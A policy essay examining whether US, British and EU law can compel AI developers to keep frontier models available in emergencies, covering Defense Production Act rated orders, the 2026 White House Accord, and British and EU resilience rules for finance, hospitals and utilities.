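In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use certain new models. Under a programme called Gold Eagle, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly needed officials' approval of the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

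If the report is right, a network defender who wants early access needs the consent of both a company and the government, and approval from one does not oblige the other to agree. Government involvement could still help in an emergency, because officials may know which power company is under attack before Anthropic does and could press for it to get access first. The benefit would depend on whether officials could add a company to the access list overnight.

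The framework was due by 1 August but was still unpublished on 13 October, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*. He says basic matters remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) had urged Trump on 9 September to release the framework. It is also unclear which companies are taking part. The NSA's deputy director did not name them when he discussed the programme in August, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

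The unpublished framework could contain a promise to keep models available in an emergency, but a hospital could not plan around it without knowing whether it covered hospitals or what would trigger it. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a hospital left off an early-access list could not rely on the order in court.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which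 Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

None of the reported commitments is a promise to keep a model running. A company could choose to include a tested backup for customers such as hospitals in its internal controls, and an auditor could then check that the backup works.

Better safety controls may also make a sudden withdrawal more likely. A safety team that discovers a dangerous flaw in a released model might advise the company to suspend it the same day, and the board might be right to agree. If hospitals were using the model to get through an epidemic, the company would have to weigh the danger of the flaw against the danger of cutting them off. It could prepare by keeping an older model ready for those hospitals, but none of the Accord's reported commitments requires that.

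## US powers to compel service in an emergency

The US government may be able to order a developer to keep serving a customer even when no contract requires it. The main law for this is *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950). Section 101 gives the president three powers that could apply to a frontier model. He can require a company to fill an order that promotes the national defence before its other orders. He can require a company to accept such an order if it is capable of filling it. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and set the amounts and conditions, if he considers this necessary for the national defence.

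For a hosted model, priority would put the Army's requests ahead of a bank's. Compelled acceptance would make the developer take the Army as a customer even if it had refused. Allocation could go further and reserve, say, a fifth of the developer's computing capacity for hospitals. Congress wrote these powers with steel mills and tank factories in mind, but the Defense Production Act now defines services to include any effort needed for a national defence programme, which probably covers running a model.

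"National defense" is also defined broadly, and includes military and energy production, homeland security, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, and emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster law. The definition clearly covers a hurricane or a cyberattack on the power grid. It does not mention epidemics, but critical infrastructure includes systems whose loss would badly damage "national public health or safety", and presidents of both parties used the Act against Covid-19. A single clinic that lost its note-taking software would probably not qualify, because the infrastructure has to be vital to the whole country. The president can use section 101 without declaring an emergency.

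The act's other civilian uses include supplying food, water and electrical repairs to Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria and baby formula during the 2022 shortage (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that an ever-expanding definition of national defence has turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. That broad definition would also let officials help a hospital network in a crisis without waiting for Congress.

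### A rated order during a cyberattack

Suppose ransomware is spreading through American hospitals and the Department of Homeland Security wants to use a frontier model to search network logs for the intruders, but the developer has little computing capacity to spare. The department could place a rated order, which the developer must fill before ordinary orders.

The Commerce Department runs the system for most industrial goods and services and has authorised certain other agencies to place rated orders for approved programmes. In 2014 it widened the permitted reasons to include homeland security, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). A hospital cannot place a rated order itself unless Commerce or one of these agencies authorises it. The Department of Health and Human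 Services handles health resources, so officials might first have to settle whether a model that reads patients' charts is an industrial or a health resource, though they could easily do that before a crisis.

CustomsMobile (2025) reproduces the rules as they stood in May 2025. The order must include a priority rating, a code for the programme it supports, a signature and a specific delivery date, so "immediately" is not enough. There are two ratings. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both.

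A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, which is too slow for an attack. An emergency order can set a shorter deadline, but the company must get at least six hours if the disaster has already happened, or 12 if it is only imminent. The developer could use all of that time just to reply, and delivery might come later still.

An agency that is already a customer can move faster by adding a rating to its existing order. The developer must then give that order preference from the date it receives the change. But if the agency also asks for ten times as much capacity, the change will probably count as a new order, with a new deadline for the developer's reply. A small contract signed in advance could therefore save several hours if it covers enough capacity to be useful.

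The developer cannot refuse the order on the ground that it has promised its machines to unrated customers. If it can't meet the delivery date for some other reason, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It may reject the order if the agency won't accept the developer's regular terms of sale, or if the developer doesn't supply the service. The Commerce Department can override these grounds for rejection.

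A company may also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some in that time, it must accept rated orders up to the amount or share of its production that it sold, whichever is greater. This matters for the powerful models that Anthropic and OpenAI have not released. A developer could refuse to supply a model it uses only internally, at least until Commerce directed otherwise, but it would have a weaker case for one it already sells to a few partners.

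The table shows who would lose capacity if the developer had 100 units and the Pentagon held 10 of them under an earlier DO order. The numbers are invented.

| Customer | Before | After a DO order for 30 units | After a DX order for 95 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 0 | 30 | 95 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Customers without a rating | 85 | 60 | 0 |
| Spare | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The DO order takes 25 units from the unrated customers, or 29% of what they had. If Homeland Security had asked for 95 units with a DO rating, the developer would have had to reject the requested delivery date, because it could not meet it without interfering with the Pentagon's order.

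The rules do not specify which unrated customers must wait. These could include hospitals, even the ones under attack, if they use the same developer's model to write notes. The developer could cut off marketing firms first, but it doesn't have to. A customer that loses service could not win damages, because the Act protects companies from liability for complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

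Developers that rent computers from other companies must pass the rating on to those suppliers. If Anthropic needed more of Amazon's computers to fill the order, it would send Amazon a rated order, and Amazon would have to give that order priority over other customers. Using the rating to buy equipment to expand a data centre requires specific permission. The agency pays for the service, but the developer may not charge more than it does for comparable unrated orders.

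Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but the threat of prison might worry its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and defying one would be contempt of court. eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2026) records amendments to these rules in July 2026, so some details may have changed since 2025.

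### Faster service, looser terms or a different model

When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026, the military already had Claude and objected to the limits on its use, so he was not seeking priority. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the legality of an order would depend on what the government demanded.

An order to supply the same model first is the easiest to defend. Agencies regularly use the priority power for defence purchases, including software and computing services, and moving an order ahead of others does not change the product. Rozenshtein regards this authority as well established.

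An order to supply the same model without Anthropic's usage limits is much more contentious. The government could argue that only the contract would change, not the model's weights or abilities. Commerce could override Anthropic's right to insist on regular terms of sale. The government could also use its allocation power, since the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic would reply that its usage policy is part of the service and that it sells no version of Claude without one. On that view, the government would be demanding a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow.

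Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, though he cites the legal researcher Charlie Bullock's view that neither side is certain to win. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, expected the government to lose in court. He told Grantham-Philips that no government had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or force it to provide a product it considered unsafe.

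Anthropic can also argue from the Act's rule against discrimination, which forbids a company to impose worse terms on a rated order than on comparable orders. The rule entitles the Pentagon to equal treatment, but the Pentagon was demanding better terms than other customers had. This suggests that the ordinary priority power is a poor basis for removing usage limits. It does not settle the case, because the allocation power is separate and has its own language about conditions.

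Allocation has few precedents. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that governments had barely used this power since the Korean War. The Commerce Department has since used it. *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026) describes an order, in effect until August 2027, that limits exports of certain recoverable minerals. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, sellers must allocate all their monthly sales to Americans unless they get an exception.

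An equivalent order for AI might reserve capacity for American hospitals. The minerals order is weaker support for removing Anthropic's restrictions, because it controls who may buy the scrap rather than what a buyer may do with it. Before issuing the order, President Trump found that the minerals were scarce and essential. The Act requires such findings before the government controls the general distribution of a "material" in the civilian market. Officials might argue that a hosted model is a service and so needs no such finding. If accepted, that argument would remove one of the few limits on the power.

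An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refuses certain tasks would be the hardest to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Baker reports that disaster and homeland security officials believe they can make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make, but he thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. By default, the regulation also lets a company reject an order for a service it does not perform.

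The text gives the government some support, because it defines services to include the "development" of a critical technology item. The president would first have to designate the technology as essential to national defence. Even then, a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges doubt that Congress gave the government vast powers in vague language. The Supreme Court used this doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

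Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one of these requests because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in court procedure. The Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, so the government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic.

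Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech. On this view, choosing which values to train into a model is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's, and the government would be forcing the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some choices made with algorithms are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The argument might be weaker for a model that sorts targets on a classified network, because few people would take its output for Anthropic's opinions. No court appears to have decided the question.

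Retraining a model would help little in a sudden emergency, because the developer would have to change it and the Pentagon would have to test it, which could take days or weeks. Removing a contractual restriction takes only a signature. An order for capacity is the one the government could win most easily in court, and it would also help most during an attack, because a network defender waiting in a queue mainly needs capacity.

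Hegseth never issued the order. When Anthropic refused his terms, he designated it a supply chain risk instead. Rozenshtein expected that if Hegseth had used the Act, Anthropic would have complied under protest, since disobedience is a crime, and immediately asked for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. In the meantime, the military would have had the service on its own terms. Rozenshtein also points out that a credible threat can make a company give in, regardless of the law. Anthropic did not, but a smaller company that could not afford the lawsuit might have.

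### What an order can and cannot achieve

The Act does not require a developer to prepare for an order before receiving one, so a company could have no backup when a war begins and still comply with the law.

Section 107 of the Act requires the president to take appropriate action to ensure that critical technology and industrial resources are available from reliable sources, both in peacetime and in a national emergency. Suggested actions include stockpiling components and developing substitutes. An administration could cite this section to justify paying for a fallback model, but the duty falls on the president and leaves him wide discretion, so a hospital could hardly sue to enforce it.

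An order works best when a company has a working service but doesn't want to sell it. During California's energy crisis, the Clinton and Bush administrations used the Act to keep electricity and gas shippers supplying the state's utilities. The shippers had the energy but feared that the utilities could not pay. A developer that refused to serve a hospital over a commercial dispute would be in a similar position. The comparison is inexact because the Act has a separate subsection for energy.

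If a fire has destroyed the developer's data centre, an order can't bring the service back. The Act lets the president compel only a company he finds capable of performing. A rating could speed up recovery by putting the developer first in line for replacement parts or another company's machines, but engineers would still have to load the model and repair whatever else had failed. An order is even less likely to help with a software fault that nobody yet understands.

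A rated order also cannot create capacity. It moves machines from one customer to another, so when every developer is short of chips, any service a hospital gains is lost by another customer. The Act's Title III lets the government finance new production with loans, guarantees and purchases, but data centres take a long time to build and would need much more money than Title III usually provides. In October 2026 the Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million in Title III money for oil refineries, a small fraction of what Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter.

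The Act exempts contracts of employment, so the government can't use it to order engineers to stay. This could become a serious weakness if many of a developer's staff objected to the work. OpenAI lost a leading robotics engineer over its Pentagon deal, and a developer forced to provide its model might lose more people, including some who know how to keep the model running.

The US government has little power over foreign developers and cannot send a binding order to Moonshot in Beijing or Mistral in Paris. It can ask allied governments to help, but they may refuse. If a foreign model's weights are open, an agency could download them and place a rated order with an American cloud company for machines to run the model. The agency would need permission to use the model and enough staff to operate it.

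An order under the Act would not necessarily settle a conflict with another government order. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers rated orders. It also handles export controls, which cut off Fable 5 in June 2026. If a hospital's foreign staff had needed the model that month, one part of the bureau might have had to give them priority while another forbade the developer to serve them. In practice, officials would have had to change the export order.

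Section 708 also lets companies make voluntary agreements to help provide for the national defence, with the president's approval. Competitors normally risk breaking antitrust law if they plan how to divide customers, but the section gives them some protection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could agree in advance which of them would serve each company's hospital customers after an outage and how much capacity each would provide. Officials would usually have to consult the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission first. Such an agreement might help hospitals more than a rated order placed after the failure, because the companies could test it beforehand.

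### The Act's expiry date and the 2027 defence bill

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have lasted only months. It lapsed in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* records that the defence bill for 2026 then moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported on 18 September that the Act would expire in December. The Energy Department's refinery announcement on 8 October is consistent with the December date.

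No further extension of the Act had become law by 8 December 2026, and Congress was still arguing over how to fund the government after 11 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that Senate leaders wanted to combine a temporary funding bill with the annual defence bill and other measures. On 7 December, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that House Republican leaders preferred a separate funding bill. The House Appropriations Committee released such a bill the next day (*Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). The bill's title includes the word "Extensions", which usually refers to prolonging expiring laws, so the bill could be a way to renew the Act for another few months.

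Some members of Congress want a longer renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend the Act by five years and change some of its powers. In June, Representative Palmer proposed adding a plain extension to September 2031 to the House's defence bill, in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026). Another proposed amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have limited government control of a material's general distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. A similar limit would be sensible for AI, since an allocation made for one epidemic could otherwise outlast it.

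The 2027 defence bill deals more with whom the Pentagon buys from than with keeping a service running. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) compares the July House and Senate versions and finds that lawmakers were pursuing frameworks for supply chain risk and bans on certain sources. These rules can keep out a supplier the Pentagon distrusts, but they don't oblige the remaining suppliers to restore a failed model.

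The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a newer text dated 8 December, names artificial intelligence in only one section heading of its title on research and testing. That heading is for a pilot programme on tools that protect the data of AI systems. Another section calls for a study of the Pentagon's semiconductor needs. Both might make the military's AI more dependable, but neither heading suggests a duty to keep AI models available. The bill was not yet law, and Congress could still change it.

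If the Defense Production Act lapsed, officials could not use it to place new rated orders, but four of its sections never expire, including those on voluntary agreements and on protecting companies from liability. For military orders, the government could instead use the Selective Service Act, an older law that lets the president demand priority for products the armed forces need. That law would be less suitable for meeting a hospital's needs during an epidemic, and a hosted model may not count as a product.

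### Communications and economic powers

A hospital needs a network connection to use a developer's model, but the rules on rated orders exclude certain communications services, which have their own emergency arrangements. Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, the president can give essential communications priority on telephone and data carriers during a war. The president can also take control of radio facilities in a wider range of emergencies, including disasters. These powers could help a hospital's requests get through a congested network, but they would not oblige the developer to answer them.

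The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president regulate or block transactions that involve foreign interests, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The president might use it to stop a hostile foreign company from buying AI services. It is a poor basis for making an American developer serve an American hospital, because that transaction need not involve any foreign interest.

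Trump said in September that national security laws and the Defense Production Act already let the government restrain dangerous AI, Phillips reported. Officials can stop a service with a letter, as they did in June, but to keep one running they also need machines and people who can operate them.

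## British and European rules on keeping services running

The British government cannot place a rated order with Anthropic or OpenAI, whose first obligations are to the US government. British and EU law therefore relies mostly on rules that require banks and hospitals to be able to cope when a supplier fails. Only a few suppliers are legally required to keep their own services resilient, and Britain has not named OpenAI or Anthropic among them.

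### A country that buys its models abroad

In August 2026, two months after the US order that suspended Fable 5, the British government ordered an estimate of what losing frontier models would cost. Ten of eleven AI tools at the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government's work, rely on American models. Both facts come from reporting by the Financial Times and Computer Weekly. As of early December, the government did not appear to have published the estimate.

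The Cabinet Office figure shows where the models come from but doesn't measure how hard they would be to replace. A tool that summarises consultation responses could probably run on an open-weight model after a few weeks of testing, and civil servants could read the responses themselves in the meantime. The cost estimate has the same problem. Losing one company's newest model for 19 days would cost far less than losing every American model at once, so a single figure would be misleading without a scenario.

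Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, has asked how much dependency is acceptable. Her committee had already criticised the government over this twice in the summer of 2026. Its *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that the public sector depended on a few large technology companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon, and that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable" with this. In July the committee wrote that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

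The July report cited the American restrictions on Anthropic's models and the later ones on OpenAI's. British users could only wait for the US Commerce Department to clear OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for public release, which it did after twelve days of restrictions, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers' goodwill for access to frontier models, because no British law entitles it to that access. In September, *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not offered the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards three months earlier. By 12 October, it was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government, according to *Britain steps up national defences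 against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

### What a British bank has to survive

Britain's most developed rules are in finance. A bank or insurer must list its important business services, such as card payments, and set an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the most disruption to that service it could tolerate. It must identify the people, technology and suppliers each service relies on and show that it could stay within the tolerance in a severe but plausible scenario. These rules have applied in full since 2025. They do not mention frontier models, but *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) points out that any model that supports an important service is one of the resources the firm must plan for.

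Suppose a bank sets a tolerance of four hours for disruption to card payments and uses a hosted model to screen them for fraud. If the model fails, the bank must get payments moving again within four hours, whether by using a second model, an older set of fixed rules or manual checks by staff. The developer has no duties under these rules and may not know that its model screens payments.

Shelby contrasts this with the rules on trustworthy AI, such as the EU's AI Act, which concern whether a system is safe, fair and well documented. A bank could satisfy all of those rules and still have no way to operate without its model. He sorts models by how important they are and by what would happen if they disappeared. The bank might switch to another model, fall back on a slower method, or have no alternative. He puts important models with no alternative in his top tier, and says the board should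 know about them and engineers should work to make them replaceable.

Shelby's most useful warning is that a fallback listed in a plan may be unable to handle the work. In a hypothetical example, a bank's AI assistant answers 10,000 customer queries a day and one employee can answer 50, so the bank would need 200 people to replace the assistant. If it has cut its call centre to 60 people because the assistant works so well, they can answer 3,000 queries and the other 7,000 go unanswered, though the plan may still list the call centre as the backup. Shelby recommends rehearsing the switch regularly and keeping enough trained staff for it, which would cancel part of the saving that made the assistant attractive.

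He also argues that a tolerance measured in hours misses a typical failure of AI. A model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse, perhaps because the developer has changed it or because the bank has started serving a different kind of customer. The time limit doesn't apply because the service is still running. Shelby therefore wants banks to set a limit on errors as well as on downtime. This is sensible, but he concedes that it is harder with a hosted model, because the bank can't see inside it and may not learn of a change. His paper is based on the text of the rules and on invented cases, so it doesn't show how many banks lack a working fallback.

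### Duties on critical suppliers

A bank can prepare to lose a supplier, but it cannot see how many other banks depend on the same one. Parliament responded in 2023 by creating a regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury may designate a supplier if a failure in its services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. The regulators look first at how many firms use the supplier and how important those firms are, then at what they use it for (*The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties*, Bank of England, PRA and FCA, 2024). The PRA (Prudential Regulation Authority) supervises banks and insurers, and the FCA (Financial Conduct Authority) supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets.

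The first critical third party designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the British or European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Google is the only leading frontier AI developer with a company on the list, and its cloud business was designated because banks run so much ordinary software on it.

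The supplier's duties are in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2024). They apply only to its "systemic" services, the ones whose failure could threaten the financial system:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Assess its own compliance and report to the regulators | Three months after designation, then every year |
| Map the people, technology and suppliers behind each systemic service | 12 months |
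| Write a plan for handling serious incidents | 12 months |
| Rehearse that plan with a representative sample of its financial customers | 12 months, then at least every two years |
| Test whether it could keep each service within a maximum level of disruption | Regularly |
| Report a serious incident to the regulators and the affected firms, with an expected recovery time | As soon as practicable |

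The first four suppliers therefore have until July 2027 to finish their incident plans and rehearse them with customers. The rules set no standard recovery time. Each supplier chooses its own "appropriate" maximum and must disclose it to customers. If a cloud company chose eight hours and a bank had promised its regulator it would recover within four, the bank would know before an outage that it had to cover the other four hours itself.

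The rules' definition of disruption includes a decline in quality and a service "not performing as intended", which is broader than Shelby's criticism of resilience rules might suggest. A model that kept responding but gave bad answers could therefore count as disrupted. Suppliers must also assess, test and approve every change to a systemic service before making it. For a frontier model, this would cover each new version and perhaps each new safety filter.

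Beyond these general duties, section 312N of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets regulators direct a designated supplier to do anything they specify, by a deadline they set, if they consider it necessary or expedient for one of their objectives. This is the nearest British equivalent to a rated order. During a shortage of computing capacity, for example, the Bank of England might direct a cloud company to keep the clearing banks' payment systems running.

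However, the penalties are poorly suited to enforcing a duty to keep services available. As a last resort, regulators can ban a supplier from serving financial firms, but that would cut off the service they were trying to keep running. Regulators are more likely to rely on public criticism and on the supplier's wish to keep its British customers.

### Why no specialist AI developer is on the list

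Shelby reports that in July 2026 major AI companies were generally expected to be designated along with cloud companies. So far only cloud companies have been. The legal test for designation probably explains much of this. If every bank in London lost Claude for a day, many analysts would have to write their own summaries, but people could still pay for groceries. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, foundation models (the general-purpose kind) made up only about a sixth of financial firms' uses of AI.

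That may be changing, as a later survey by the same regulators found third-party AI in 53% of "high-materiality" systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The figure supports designating a developer only if one company supplies a large part of that AI, since third-party AI also includes narrow products such as credit-scoring software. The Treasury can designate a developer without a recommendation from the regulators, and the law does not limit the number of designations, though the Treasury expects to make few.

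The rules could also affect a developer indirectly. A designated supplier must take reasonable steps to make sure companies essential to its systemic services know about its duties, help it meet them and give the regulators relevant information. If Amazon's platform for hosted models became a systemic service and banks used it mainly for Claude, Amazon would have to seek that cooperation from Anthropic, but it could not promise that Anthropic would keep the model running.

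If Anthropic itself had been on the list in June 2026, the most relevant rule would have been the one on ending a service. It requires a designated supplier to prepare for the termination of a systemic service "for any reason", with arrangements to close it in an orderly way and, where applicable, transfer it to someone else. Banks would still have lost Fable 5, but with such arrangements already in place, Anthropic might have moved them to Opus 4.8 automatically, even at 90 minutes' notice, and told them what would change.

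A stronger safeguard is to use several suppliers at once. Form3, a payment processor, says it runs its services on several cloud providers so that payments continue if one fails. A bank could do the same with models from two developers, but it would have to pay for both and check that they gave similar answers.

### The EU's rules for finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and resembles the British system. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must test their technology, plan for the loss of suppliers and report major incidents. They have to send the first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The rules also cover hosted AI models, as they do any other technology that supports a financial service.

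DORA also affects developers through their contracts. When a bank buys technology for a critical or important function, the contract must require the supplier to keep the service running for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere. A French bank that bought Claude directly for such a function would need this term. The same term would have helped Windsurf when Anthropic cut it off in 2025, but DORA didn't apply because Windsurf wasn't a financial firm. Few other European laws come as close to requiring a developer to keep its model available, and this requirement depends on a customer signing a contract for a critical or important function.

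EU supervisors can also designate critical suppliers. They had named 19 by July 2026, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists some, including IBM, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the 19. The supervisors started from registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, so a developer that banks reach mainly through Microsoft or Amazon may look less important in the data than it is.

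European supervisors have less power over these suppliers than British ones. They can inspect a supplier and recommend changes, but they cannot order it to keep a service running. If it withholds information, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for at most six months. For a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, that would be up to about $1.8 million a day. As in Britain, the strongest measure removes the service. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can eventually make banks suspend their use of it.

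### Hospitals and utilities

Outside finance, the main EU law is the cybersecurity directive NIS2. It covers larger hospitals, energy and water companies, public administration and cloud providers, among others. These organisations must manage the security of their supply chains and have plans for backup, disaster recovery and crisis management. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and usually a final report within a month.

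A hospital that lost its note-writing model would have to keep treating patients under its continuity plan, and might have to report the failure if it seriously disrupted care. NIS2 sets no deadline for the developer to restore the model. The developer might have its own duties if its hosted service counts as cloud computing, which the directive defines broadly. Those duties would concern the security of its systems and would not require it to accept or keep any particular hospital as a customer.

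British hospitals come under regulations from 2018, which the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update. The bill would also let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, extending the idea behind the financial regime to hospitals and utilities. In October 2026 the government said it would consider using the bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Its main concerns were attacks and AI agents that escape human control. In the same announcement, it told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. In a crisis, a minister who followed this advice might want a model switched off while hospitals wanted to keep using it.

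### Safety law and market emergencies

The EU's AI Act is the only law in this section that clearly binds frontier developers directly, including American ones that offer models in the EU. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. As RUSI notes, the EU's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the Act gives it no power to make a developer keep one available.

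The Act's separate rules on high-risk systems come closer to requiring continuity of service. They cover uses such as emergency patient triage and require systems to be robust, which may involve backups or fail-safe plans. A fail-safe plan could simply return the decision to a nurse. A deal reached in May 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

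The EU also has a law for market emergencies, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026. Lawmakers drafted it after member states blocked exports of masks to one another during the Covid-19 pandemic. Once the Council, which represents national governments, has declared an emergency, the Commission can ask companies in the EU to prioritize orders for crisis-relevant goods. A company may decline such a request, whereas under the Defense Production Act it needs a permitted reason to reject a rated order.

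The European procedure would be a poor way to get a model for hospitals in an epidemic, because it covers goods, whereas hosted access is a service, and it applies to companies established in the EU. It might, however, help a hospital group get servers to run an open-weight model.

| Law | Who has the main duty | Specialist AI developers | Could it make a US developer supply a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
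| British resilience rules for finance | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | No direct duty | No |
| British critical third parties regime | Nine designated suppliers | None designated | Perhaps, if the Treasury had designated the developer |
| DORA | Financial firms, with oversight of designated suppliers | None among the 19 designated by July 2026 | Only for a limited period, under a bank's contract |
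| NIS2 | Hospitals, utilities, cloud companies and others | Possibly covered as cloud companies | No |
| AI Act | Developers and users of AI | Covered without designation | No, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn |
| Market emergency law | Companies that accept a priority request | No specific duty | No |

### How far these laws reach

British rules for critical suppliers apply wherever the supplier carries out its services, so they cover a data centre in Virginia that serves London banks, but they are harder to enforce there. The cloud companies on the list are European or British subsidiaries, such as Google Cloud EMEA Limited. A regulator can summon a subsidiary's managers in London, but the people who can restart a model may work for the parent company in California.

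The problem is worst when the US government orders the cut-off. A direction from the Bank of England to keep a model running would not protect the developer from American criminal penalties. A copy of the weights in a British data centre might not help either. American export controls can still cover American technology after it leaves the country, and the operator's parent company would probably obey them.

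According to RUSI, Microsoft pledged in its 2025 European Digital Commitments to sue if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. This is more than Anthropic offered its customers in June, but a lawsuit would keep the service running only if a judge suspended the order quickly. As a host, Microsoft also cannot use the pledge to make Anthropic or OpenAI keep supplying a model.

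British ministers have broader emergency powers at home. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations in a serious emergency, including ones that requisition property. They could in theory take over a data centre and have engineers run an open-weight model there. They would still need the developer's cooperation to run a closed model.

British and European rules are more useful when no foreign order conflicts with them. A British regulator could direct a designated supplier to restore a payment service after an outage, and a French bank could hold a developer to its transition period after a commercial dispute. It is less clear how much the rules would help in a worldwide shortage of capacity. If the US government placed a rated order with Anthropic during a cyberattack, London banks could lose capacity to it. An English court might not accept the American law that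 protects Anthropic from damages, but it would rule long after the banks had needed their fallback.

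## Arguments for and against an emergency duty to serve

No general law in the United States or Britain requires an AI developer to restore its model for hospitals first if a fire destroys its data centre. Legislators could create such a duty, and they would have precedents in the similar duties they have long imposed on railways, telephone companies and power stations.

### From inns to electricity

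Most businesses may turn a customer away for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. But a common carrier, a company that offers to transport goods, passengers or messages for the general public, must accept anyone who can pay a reasonable price unless it has a good reason to refuse, such as a full train or a leaking barrel of acid. Innkeepers have a similar duty, which protected travellers who reached the only inn after dark and had nowhere else to go. English courts have applied it since at least the fourteenth century, as Ramzanali and Rajan note in *AI Neutrality* (2026), a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator.

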